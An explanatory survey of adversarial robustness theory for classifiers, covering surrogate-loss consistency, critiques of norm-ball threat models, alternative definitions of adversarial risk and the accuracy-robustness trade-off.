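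The name is easiest to understand when the decision boundary is a curve in the plane. The inputs that the attacker can move across the boundary lie in a strip of width ε on either side. The area of a thin strip is roughly its length times its width, so dividing by ε leaves roughly the length of the boundary, weighted by how densely the data lie along it. In the bell-curve example, the boundary is the single point 0. The perimeter is 0.254 at ε = 0.1 and approaches 0.242, the density of the data at that point, as ε shrinks. Bungert and colleagues call the perimeter "nonlocal" because at a fixed ε it depends on the whole strip, not only on the boundary.

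Minimising adversarial risk is therefore the same as minimising ordinary risk plus a penalty on the boundary. The penalty is zero for a boundary through empty space and large for one that winds through dense data. Suppose a classifier on the plane mostly answers − but has a small island of + answers, with radius 0.1, drawn to capture a cluster of + inputs. If ε is 0.3, the attacker can move every input in the island out of it, so the + inputs there are still misclassified under attack. The attacker can also get every − input within 0.4 of the island's centre misclassified, an area 16 times as large as the island. An island of radius less than ε can never lower the adversarial risk.

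Bungert and colleagues also use the perimeter to turn the problem into a convex one, in which every local minimum is a global minimum. They replace the choice between + and − with a function that takes values from 0 to 1, and the perimeter with the function's total variation, a measure of how much it changes within the attacker's reach. Thresholding a solution at a suitable level gives a best classifier for the original problem. But the unknown is a function on the entire input space, so convexity alone doesn't make the problem easy in thousands of dimensions. The identity is also exact only for the 0/1 loss, whereas adversarial training minimises a surrogate loss.

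### Surrogate losses that fail under attack

As in the linear case, a network for two classes typically produces a score f(x) and predicts + if the score is positive and − otherwise. A surrogate loss φ is then a decreasing function of the margin y·f(x), where y = ±1. Two common choices are the hinge loss, φ(t) = max(0, 1 − t), and the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes.

Without an attacker, there is a satisfying theory of when this substitution is safe. A surrogate is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of score functions that drives the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the classification error to its minimum. A convex φ is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, and both the hinge and logistic losses do. Adversarial consistency is the same requirement with both risks taken under attack. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The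 Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, prove that a continuous, decreasing φ that tends to zero has this property if and only if

inf over t of ½(φ(t) + φ(−t)) < φ(0)

The left-hand side is the lowest average loss that any score can achieve at an input where both labels are equally likely. The condition requires some nonzero score to have a strictly lower average loss there than a score of zero. No convex φ satisfies it, because convexity makes the average of φ(t) and φ(−t) at least φ(0). Meunier and colleagues showed in 2022 that convex surrogates fail, using a counterexample that Frank and Niles-Weed adapt.

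If both classes follow the same uniform distribution on a ball of radius ε, the inputs carry no information about the label, so the lowest possible error is ½, with or without an attacker. A classifier that gives the centre of the ball a score of 1/n and every other point a score of −1/n labels only the centre positive. The attacker can make it misclassify any negative input by moving that input to the centre, and a positive input at the centre by moving it slightly away. Positive inputs elsewhere are already misclassified, so the classifier's adversarial error is 1.

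Each attacked input has a surrogate loss of φ(−1/n), which approaches φ(0) as n grows. For a convex φ, that limit is the lowest possible adversarial surrogate risk, so training could bring the surrogate risk arbitrarily close to its minimum while every prediction fails under attack. The table compares the hinge loss with the ρ-margin loss, φ(t) = min(1, max(0, 1 − t/ρ)), for ρ = 1 and n = 100.

| Scores | Adversarial error | Adversarial hinge risk | Adversarial ρ-margin risk |
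|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 everywhere | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 at the centre, −0.01 elsewhere | 1 | 1.01 | 1 |

The disastrous classifier is within 0.01 of the optimum under the hinge loss but 0.5 away under the ρ-margin loss. The ρ-margin loss equals 1 for every score on the wrong side, however large, so a confident answer that is right half the time has an average loss of only ½. Scores close to zero barely reduce the loss, so they are no longer nearly optimal.

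A non-convex loss can still fail the condition. The sigmoid loss φ(t) = 1/(1 + eᵗ) does, because φ(t) and φ(−t) always add up to 1, so their average is never below φ(0) = ½. Shifting the curve to 1/(1 + eᵗ⁻ᵃ) with a > 0 raises φ(0) above ½, and the loss then satisfies the condition. The ρ-margin loss has a drawback in training. It is flat on the wrong side, so its gradient is zero for an input that the classifier gets clearly wrong and can't be used to correct the error, whereas the hinge loss always has a slope there.

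### When convex losses are safe

Two classes with identical distributions are an extreme case, and a loss that is inconsistent there may still be consistent on other distributions. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, shows that for data with a probability density, a convex loss is adversarially consistent exactly when the best classifier under attack is unique. Unique here means that if two best classifiers disagree in some region, that region can be relabelled in any way without raising the adversarial risk.

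The counterexample violates this. Always answering + and always answering − are both optimal there, but one mixture of the two, which answers + only at the centre, has an error of 1. For two bell curves with equal variance, uniqueness holds exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means. With means ±1, the hinge loss is therefore consistent for ε below 1 and inconsistent from 1 onwards, where constant answers become optimal. For two bell curves with the same mean and different variances, uniqueness holds for every ε. Frank also cites a distribution on which uniqueness fails for every ε above zero, although the best classifier without an attacker is unique. It is not yet known what guarantees uniqueness for well-behaved data in general.

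Consistency concerns only the limit, and a training run always stops short of it. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, bounds how far the adversarial error can then be from its minimum. Write "excess" for the amount by which a risk exceeds its lowest possible value. For any adversarially consistent loss,

excess adversarial error ≤ 2.62 / (φ(0) − c) × excess adversarial surrogate risk

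where c is the left-hand side of the consistency condition and 2.62 stands for (3 + √5)/2. For the ρ-margin loss, φ(0) − c is ½, so the factor is about 5.2. If the surrogate risk is within 0.01 of its minimum, the adversarial error is within about 0.05 of its own. Frank notes that the constant may not be the best possible, and cites a sharper result for the ρ-margin loss that reduces the factor to 1.

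For convex losses, bounds of this kind require an assumption about the data. The simplest is that the lowest adversarial risk is zero, as when the classes lie more than 2ε apart. If the attacker can cause an error on an input, the score somewhere in the ball around it is zero or has the wrong sign, so the adversarial surrogate loss on that input is at least φ(0). The adversarial error is therefore at most the adversarial surrogate risk divided by φ(0). For the hinge loss, φ(0) is 1, so an adversarial hinge risk of 0.03 guarantees an adversarial error of at most 3%.

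When the lowest risk is above zero, the bound depends on how ambiguous the labels become after an optimal attack. If the probability of the label + differs from ½ by at least a at every attacked input, the factor for the hinge loss is about 1.3/a, which grows without limit as a approaches zero. Frank gives an example with two separated intervals, in which a quarter of the inputs in one interval and three quarters in the other have the label +. As long as the attacker cannot reach the gap's midpoint from either side, a is ¼ and the factor is again about 5.2.

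Overlapping bell curves have no such minimum, since some attacked inputs are always arbitrarily close to ambiguous. Frank proves a weaker, curved bound for them that depends on how much probability lies near the ambiguous point. The bound gets worse as ε approaches half the distance between the means, and fails completely there. It is also hard to check in advance whether a problem is favourable, because labels that are clear-cut in the original data can become ambiguous once the attacker moves the inputs. Nobody has yet found general conditions on the original data that prevent this.

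## The case that real attackers do not fit a norm ball

A norm ball describes an attacker who receives an input that someone else chose and can change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers are limited in this way, and found no convincing example. Well over fifty papers on defences had assumed such an attacker.

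### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker has to start from a given input and by what constraints the submitted input must meet.

| Kind of attack | Starts from a given input? | What must remain true | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Yes | Nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Yes | The content is still recognisable | A pirated broadcast |
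| Non-suspicious input | No | It seems genuine to a person | A disguise worn past security guards |
| Content-constrained input | No | It carries a particular payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | No | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The norm ball most closely matches the indistinguishable perturbation. The last three kinds of attack have no original input, so there is no x around which to define U(x).

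People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches try to get past copy-detection software by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Viewers can see the difference but don't mind, because they want the attack to succeed.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that stealth is often useful. An unnoticed attack can go on for longer and is easier to deny. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one, so invisibility is a preference, whereas U(x) is supposed to describe the limit on what an attacker can submit.

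They also examined the examples researchers use to justify the norm ball. A common one is a stop sign that an attacker alters subtly so that self-driving cars misread it. The attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Cars already have to cope with missing signs because the wind blows them over. A driver also gains little from a number plate that only a computer misreads if a person may check the photograph before the ticket becomes final.

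### Large changes that look harmless

Some attackers do need to avoid notice, and a norm ball might still be a good model of them if closeness in the norm meant looking alike. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that closeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for two inputs to look alike.

Two images can look alike to a person without being close in norm. A slight rotation or shift made a network mistake a small photograph of a dog for a cat and one of a horse for a truck. Both photographs look much the same as before, yet at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each had changed, one of them by at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83. These ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances are roughly 30 times the usual leaderboard radii of 8/255 and 0.5. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to include the altered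 pictures would be useless, since every ball of that size, whichever picture it is centred on, would also contain the same uniform grey image.

To show that closeness isn't sufficient for similarity, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States for three online studies, one each for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Each participant sorted 25 images into ten categories. Some saw unaltered images, some saw adversarial examples made to fool a network, and others saw images that were also close to the originals but made to fool people as well. No participant saw both an original and its altered version. If separate groups label the two images differently, the images can't look alike. With this design, the researchers avoided asking people what they mean by "similar".

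The ℓ0 study used 75 handwritten digits. After about 31 of the 784 pixels (4%) were changed, people gave the original label only 3% of the time. The fixed-label convention fails for such images, and adversarial training on them would teach a network answers that people consider wrong. Sharif and colleagues add that the thresholds used for published adversarial examples also admit images that people would read differently, though this doesn't mean the published examples are noticeable.

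That result is for the norm where it is least surprising. Goodfellow, who prefers ℓ∞ for digits, found a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 pixels, so changing 31 pixels goes about halfway from one to the other. Still, a better norm may not solve the problem. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested a range of pixel norms and several alternatives, including distances inside a neural network, against the smallest differences that people notice. None of them matched. The pixel 3-norm, which hardly anyone uses, came closest, but even that varied a good deal from image to image.

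Changes of colour and texture can also be hard to spot. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), 598 people saw pairs of images for three seconds and chose which one was realistic. They picked the recoloured image 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

### Inputs with no original

A spammer can create an image from scratch to get an advertisement past a filter. There is no earlier, correctly classified image to measure it against, and no reason for it to be close to anything in the test set.

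An attacker who can choose the input may not need to alter it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which Sharif and colleagues used in their studies, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, so an attacker drawing images at random from that set would need about eight tries on average to find an error. Adversarial training often raises the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier.

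*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that does not confine attackers to a norm ball. Classifiers must tell birds from bicycles, but may abstain. Attackers receive the classifier's code and the trained model, and may submit any image. A single image breaks the defence if every human judge agrees that it is unmistakably a bird and the classifier confidently answers "bicycle", or the reverse.

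In the contest designed by Brown and colleagues, abstaining on an attacker's image never counted as a mistake. To rule out a classifier that abstains on everything, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images. Half the prize money was to go to the first defence to survive 90 days, and the other half to attackers. The organisers wanted defences to beat three fixed attacks in a warm-up before they opened the contest. Two of these attacks search over pixels, and the third rotates and shifts the image.

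The contest comes much closer than adversarial risk to the worst-case risk of Uesato and colleagues, which counts the worst valid input anywhere. But people have to label the attacks, whereas inputs inside a norm ball are assumed to keep the original input's label, so the proposal limits each team to ten attacks a day. The contest also needs a task on which people agree. Brown and colleagues concede that classifiers may be able to avoid all confident mistakes only on unambiguous tasks.

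### Text, programs and network traffic

A norm ball models an attacker who can move an input by any small amount in any direction. Text can't be changed this way, since no word lies halfway between "free" and "prize". Limiting the number of changed letters is not much better. Changing one letter turns "now" into "not" and may reverse the meaning of a message, while a spammer can misspell a dozen telltale words and still be understood. Changing a single byte of a program may stop it from running.

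A norm ball can also contain inputs that no attacker could produce, because a classifier's features may depend on one another. Suppose an intrusion detector records that a connection sent 10 packets, 5,000 bytes, and 500 bytes per packet on average. A ball around this record contains points where the average is 510 and the totals are unchanged, which is impossible for a real connection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives such correlated and constrained features as one reason why gradient attacks are impractical against classifiers that detect network intrusions.

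For inputs like these, the norm ball can both include points the attacker cannot reach, which overstates the adversarial risk, and leave out changes the attacker can easily make, which understates it. The measured risk is then not a lower bound on any quantity that matters to the operator. Researchers have since avoided some of these errors by defining perturbation sets for rotations, text and programs.

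### Attackers who need only the function

A malware author needs a program that still does its damage, and nobody looks at the bytes. Some viruses encrypt their payload and randomise the routine that decrypts it, so two copies can behave identically while sharing little code. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that such an author would take a random malicious program from the training data and make only a few changes to the features the defender measures.

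They tried the same idea on handwritten digits, where preserving function means keeping the digit readable to a person. They attacked the network of Mądry and colleagues, then the best ℓ∞ defence on that dataset, and reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing only background pixels. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six attempts, and required no knowledge of the network.

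A larger radius would not have helped in this 2018 test. The altered images were so far from the originals that a ball big enough to include them would also include images of other digits, and no classifier can be robust on that ball. A defence against the background attack needs a set that includes distant images of the same digit but excludes nearer images of other digits.

### What attackers do in practice

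In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) examined what attackers actually do, rather than what they could do. The group, which included people from Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence, argued that real attackers get past machine learning with simple tactics. In his slides, Apruzzese (2023) says the group searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

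*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* uses data from a security company's phishing detector, a deep learning system in daily use. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which lay close to its decision boundary. The paper's case study presents 100 evasive phishing pages. Anderson and Roundy, who co-wrote the paper, later described 11 evasion tactics that phishers use, according to Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (2023).

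*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 24 (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI system. Only five of them described an attack on the machine learning itself. Two of these attacks were poisoning, meaning tampering with the training data, and three were evasion. In one evasion case, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their results. The other two involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. The recruitment case is therefore the one fairly clear example of deliberate evasion in the survey, and it doesn't sound like a small perturbation.

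Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% gave third parties the access to both the model and its inputs needed for a white-box attack, in which the attacker can inspect the model. The figure rose to 34.6% when the attacker did not need to inspect the model.

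About 37% of the sample allowed outsiders no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Only 5% set the limit between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the 11 published black-box attacks in the comparison needed. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker. However, about 24% of the sample allowed more than 1,000 queries, which is also enough for those eight attacks, so the mismatch is smaller than the 5% figure suggests.

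The 2023 view hasn't changed much in intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cites Apruzzese for the lack of concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients against intrusion detection systems. It considers blind changes, made without any access to the model, the most practical attack.

This field evidence does not measure how far real attackers move their inputs. The ball limits what an attacker may submit, not how they search for it, and someone without gradients can still find a small change by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection this way. Its main attack uses gradients to choose which positions in a file to alter, but an attacker without them could try random alterations, keep the best one and repeat. The field evidence therefore counts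 more against the assumption of full knowledge than against the ball. The examples of spam, malware and pirated video are better evidence against the ball.

### Evasions that nobody records

When an evasion succeeds completely, the classifier records a harmless input. The evasion enters an incident database only if somebody notices the damage, traces it to the classifier and makes it public. The phishing data have a related gap, because Apruzzese and colleagues looked at samples the detector was uncertain about. This leaves out any phishing page that the detector confidently judged harmless, which is the result an attacker would like best.

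The number of missed attacks may be large. In 2024, *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* found that Chrome's built-in protection detected only 14% of phishing websites. This figure can support either side. If crude pages get through so often, few phishers have any reason to compute gradients. But it also means that most of the pages that succeed are missing from the detector's own records, so we can't learn from those records how the successful attackers work.

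The surveys depend on what practitioners noticed and were willing to report. Nine of the 24 people who reported a circumvention in the 2022 survey gave no usable detail. The participants were unpaid volunteers, many recruited through online communities and direct messages. Even a random sample of 139 people who notice everything could include no cases of an attack whose true rate is about 2%. All of these studies also describe attackers facing the defences in use at the time, and attackers might turn to harder tactics if defenders blocked the simple ones.

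### The defenders' reply

Most defenders of the norm ball concede that it is unrealistic but still value it as a minimum requirement. Goodfellow co-wrote the critique by Gilmer and colleagues but disagreed with one part of it. His co-authors argue that a classifier with more errors across the inputs available to an attacker ought to be easier to attack, so a defence that raises ordinary test error is suspect. Goodfellow replies that the number of errors usually does not matter to an attacker, who cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The fast gradient sign method selects a tiny part of the input space, and in most undefended networks it almost always finds an error there.

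He would therefore choose between classifiers according to how often an attacker is present. Suppose an ordinary network misclassifies 5% of untouched images and 100% of attacked ones, while a robust network misclassifies 13% and 53%. If attackers supply a share q of the inputs, the error rates are 5 + 95q and 13 + 40q per cent, and the robust network is better once q exceeds about 15%. In a 2018 comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, the break-even share for one defence was 7.1%. The argument assumes that real attackers use the kind of attack in the test. If they send rotated images or programs with encrypted payloads, we can infer little from the 53%.

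Security engineers prefer not to rely on secrecy, since models leak and people can build copies. Gilmer and colleagues accept this, but warn that assuming an attacker knows everything can be too pessimistic, and that planning for such an attacker should not come at the expense of defences against crude attacks that are much more likely.

### Data that would settle it

The most useful data would come from inputs that a deployed classifier accepted. An operator could draw a random sample of them, regardless of the classifier's confidence, and have people establish what each one was. The operator could then estimate the rate of successful evasion, including unreported cases. For each evasion, the operator would also need the attacker's earlier attempts, to see whether the attacker started from an existing input and, if so, how far the final version differed from it. If most successful attacks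 on image classifiers were small changes to a given picture, the critics would be wrong about those systems.

Someone would have to sort the cases so that demonstrations aren't counted as crimes, and could do so with the questions used in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023). The paper reviewed attacks described as real, mostly from a public catalogue called MITRE ATLAS, and asked whether each attack would serve a real attacker's goals, whether ordinary security measures would stop it, and whether academics had staged it.

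Even a complete record of attacks would not show whether robustness inside the norm ball protects anyone. To test this, an operator could randomly split incoming traffic between two classifiers with similar ordinary accuracy, only one of them adversarially trained, and compare how many evasions get past each. The trial would have to run long enough for attackers to adapt, because a defence may do well for the first few weeks only because it is unfamiliar.

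## What happens to the definition when the constraint is loosened

If norm balls leave out most real attacks, an obvious remedy is to enlarge the perturbation set. But letting the attacker submit any input makes the problem pointless under the definition used so far. If a classifier gives at least two different answers, then for every input x with label y, the attacker can submit a point z that gets an answer other than y. The worst-case 0/1 loss is then 1 for every input, so the adversarial risk is 1. A classifier that always gives the same answer errs only on inputs from the other classes, because the attacker cannot change its answer.

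Suppose 20% of messages are spam. A filter that makes no mistakes on unaltered messages has an adversarial risk of 1, and so does one that guesses at random. A filter that lets every message through has a risk of 0.2, so the filter with the lowest adversarial risk is one that ignores their content.

This collapse begins well before U(x) covers the whole input space. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) analyse a case where each input is a random string of bits and the true label is positive when certain bits all equal 1. Suppose the string has 1,000 bits, ten of them determine the label, and the classifier has learned the rule perfectly. By their formula, its adversarial risk is 0.62 if an attacker can flip five bits, and 1 if the attacker can flip ten, which is 1% of the string.

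The cause is the fixed-label convention, which keeps a string's original label after the attack. An attacker who sets all ten bits to 1 turns a negative string into a positive one, but the formula still counts the classifier's correct answer, "positive", as an error.

### Three ways to count an error

Let c(x) be the true label of x. The definitions differ in the condition that the substitute z must meet for the attack on x to count.

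- **Fixed label:** f(z) ≠ c(x). The classifier's answer at z differs from the true label of the original.
- **Error region:** f(z) ≠ c(z). The classifier is wrong about z itself. Diochnos and colleagues recommend this definition.
- **Reference classifier:** f(x) = g(x) = g(z), but f(z) ≠ g(z). Here g is a trusted classifier, such as a person. The attack counts if f agreed with g at x and g sees no change of class, but f changes its answer. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed this version.

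(Some papers use a fourth test, f(z) ≠ f(x), which makes no reference to the truth.)

A one-dimensional example shows how much these can differ. Let x be uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, let the true label be the sign of x, and let ε = 0.2. The reference classifier always predicts the true label.

| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Fixed label | Error region | Reference classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
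| + above 0 (perfect) | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| + above 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| + everywhere | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |

Under the fixed-label definition, the perfect classifier fails on every input within 0.2 of zero, because the attacker can move each one across the boundary. With the threshold at 0.1, the inputs at risk lie between −0.1 and 0.3, an interval of the same length, so the risk is the same. Every threshold from −0.2 to 0.2 has a fixed-label risk of 0.20, and the pairing argument for the lowest achievable risk shows that no classifier does better. Minimising this risk could therefore produce a classifier that gets 10% of ordinary inputs wrong.

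The other two definitions do separate the first two classifiers. The second classifier is wrong between 0 and 0.1, and an attacker can move any input between −0.2 and 0.3 into that interval. These inputs make up a quarter of the total. Those between 0 and 0.1 (5% of all inputs) are errors even without an attacker. Those between 0.1 and 0.3 (10%) are positive and stay positive when the attacker moves them, but the classifier then labels them negative. The reference definition counts only this group. Those between −0.2 and 0 (10%) start out negative and become positive when the attacker moves them, but the classifier still labels them negative.

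If the attacker can submit any number from −1 to 1, the fixed-label risks of the three classifiers become 1, 1 and 0.5, so the collapse occurs again. The error-region risks are 0, 1 and 1, and the reference risks are 0, 0.45 and 0. Both alternatives correctly give the perfect classifier a risk of zero.

Both the reference and error-region definitions give some odd results. A constant classifier has zero risk under the reference definition because its output never changes, so that definition is useful only alongside ordinary risk. When the attacker is unlimited, the error-region definition assigns a risk of 1 to any classifier with a reachable mistake, whether it has one or thousands.

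A limited attacker can sometimes do nearly as much damage as an unlimited one. For uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits, Diochnos and colleagues show that flipping about 117 bits is enough to raise any classifier's error-region risk from 1% to 50%, and flipping about 234 is enough to raise it to 99%. This is because, with so many dimensions, almost every string lies close to any set that contains 1% of them. They caution that the result doesn't cover distributions like those of real images.

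### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on untouched inputs. The choice of definition also affects the long-running dispute over whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a data distribution for which robustness and accuracy conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is only weakly predictive, with a normal distribution of mean ηy and variance 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that averages these weak coordinates is over 99% accurate. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift all of them so that they have the same distribution as those of the other class. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier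 with 99% ordinary accuracy then has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

The bound comes from comparing attacked inputs with natural ones. In 5% of natural inputs, the first coordinate contradicts the weak ones. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, so it must usually follow the weak coordinates. An attacked input whose first coordinate is correct looks exactly like one of these natural inputs from the other class, so the classifier usually follows the weak coordinates there too. Such inputs make up 95% of attacked inputs, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 19% of the total. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. The earlier example with one strong coordinate and 100 weak ones works the same way.

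Suggala and colleagues consider the conflict an artefact of the fixed-label convention. They minimise

ordinary risk + λ × adversarial risk

where the adversarial risk is the one relative to g, and λ ≥ 0 sets its weight. Suppose g is a Bayes classifier, meaning one with the lowest possible ordinary risk. Setting f = g makes the first term as small as it can be and the second term zero. Any minimiser must therefore also have the lowest possible ordinary risk, whatever the value of λ. They prove the same for the logistic loss, if the label probabilities stay some fixed distance away from ½.

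For the fixed-label version, they prove that there is no conflict if some Bayes classifier gives the same answer throughout the ball around almost every input. If no Bayes classifier does, then beyond some value of λ every minimiser has less than the best possible accuracy. In their fixed-label objective, the adversarial term leaves out ordinary errors, so λ = 1 gives the usual adversarial risk. In the example on the interval with λ = 2, the perfect classifier scores 0 + 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 and the classifier with its threshold at 0.1 scores 0.05 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.35, so minimising the objective now favours the less accurate classifier.

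Even without a conflict, ordinary training may not produce a robust classifier. Suggala and colleagues give an example of a linear classifier whose error is within 2 percentage points of the best possible, but whose adversarial risk relative to g is at least 95%. It puts small weights on thousands of irrelevant coordinates, and these weights have little effect until an attacker changes all of those coordinates at once.

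The two theorems are compatible because they treat the label of a tampered input differently. In the data of Tsipras and colleagues, a Bayes classifier has no adversarial risk relative to itself, because the attack usually changes the classifier's own best guess and therefore doesn't count. If a spammer pads a message with innocent words until it resembles ordinary mail, it is still spam, so the fixed label is the right one. A reference classifier that judged the message by its word statistics would fail to count the evasion that the filter is meant to stop. The label of a photograph, however, depends on what people see in it, so if an attacker repaints a cat as a dog, the correct label changes to "dog".

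Benchmark images may not resemble the data of Tsipras and colleagues. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets. Excluding a few duplicates and noisy images, even the closest pairs were separated by at least three times the usual attack radius. A gap of twice the radius is enough for a classifier that picks the nearest class to be, in principle, both accurate and robust.

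Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods. Robustly trained networks did much better on their training images than on test images, and adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two of the methods. They acknowledge that they measured samples and not the underlying distribution, a limitation shared by the matching results of Bhagoji and colleagues. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits with few training images but reduced it with the full dataset, so more data, at least on that scale, did not remove the loss of accuracy.

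Tsipras and colleagues also answer the objection that people are both accurate and robust. On some benchmarks people are less accurate than machines, perhaps because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. Even where a perfect robust classifier exists, part of a network's accuracy may come from such features, and the network will lose that part when robust training makes the features unusable.

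The newest theory supports the optimists, with conditions. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study classifiers that can divide the input space in any way. They prove that, for suitably regular data, the decision boundary of the best classifier under attack lies within a constant times √ε of the Bayes boundary, or within a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. They don't bound how many extra errors this shift causes. The result is also informative only when ε is small compared with the scale on which the data vary, whereas the attacker of Tsipras and colleagues can erase the difference between the classes in 10,000 coordinates. For finite samples, the proof needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension, which is infeasible for images.

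In practice, robust models still lose accuracy on untouched images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, published up to 2024, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 3.5 percentage points for ℓ2 models on CIFAR-10, 7.6 for ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 it was 17.5, or 14.0 for the ten models compared with a network of exactly the same design. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. These figures measure the loss under today's training methods and can't show whether a better method would avoid it. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still treats the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as an open problem.

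### Changing the label but not the answer

In the interval example, a tenth of the inputs became positive under attack while the classifier still classified them as negative. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, study such invariance attacks, which change an input's true label but leave the classifier's output unchanged. A constant classifier is immune to ordinary adversarial examples but completely exposed to invariance attacks. They argue that the debate about accuracy and robustness should therefore also cover whether the classifier responds to changes that alter the true label.

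A classifier that ignores part of its input can fail in both ways. Jacobsen and colleagues consider two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and a classifier that predicts which sphere a point is on. It measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates. An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can shift some of the distance into the ignored coordinates, so that the classifier places the point on the inner sphere although it is still on the outer one. An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can add distance in the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier's prediction doesn't change. A test that uses only ordinary adversarial examples would find no failures on the inner sphere.

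Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tried invariance attacks on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each image, their program slightly rotated and shifted the training images of other digits, found the one closest to the original, and changed the original towards it as far as the norm allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with untouched digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

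| Attack | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated (about 26 pixels changed) | 55% |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

One of the tested networks had a certificate at ℓ∞ radius 0.4 for 87% of test images. On the 100 automatically generated images at that radius, the network gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof that the network's label won't change within the radius is correct, but for many of these images the unchanged label is wrong.

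Undefended networks agreed with people more often than networks built to resist attacks. On the automated ℓ0 images that had changed class, an undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time and a network designed to resist ℓ0 attacks 38%. On the corresponding ℓ∞ images at radius 0.3, the figures were 33% for the undefended network and 0% for an adversarially trained one, though both come from only about 20 images. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at increasing radii and found that agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended one.

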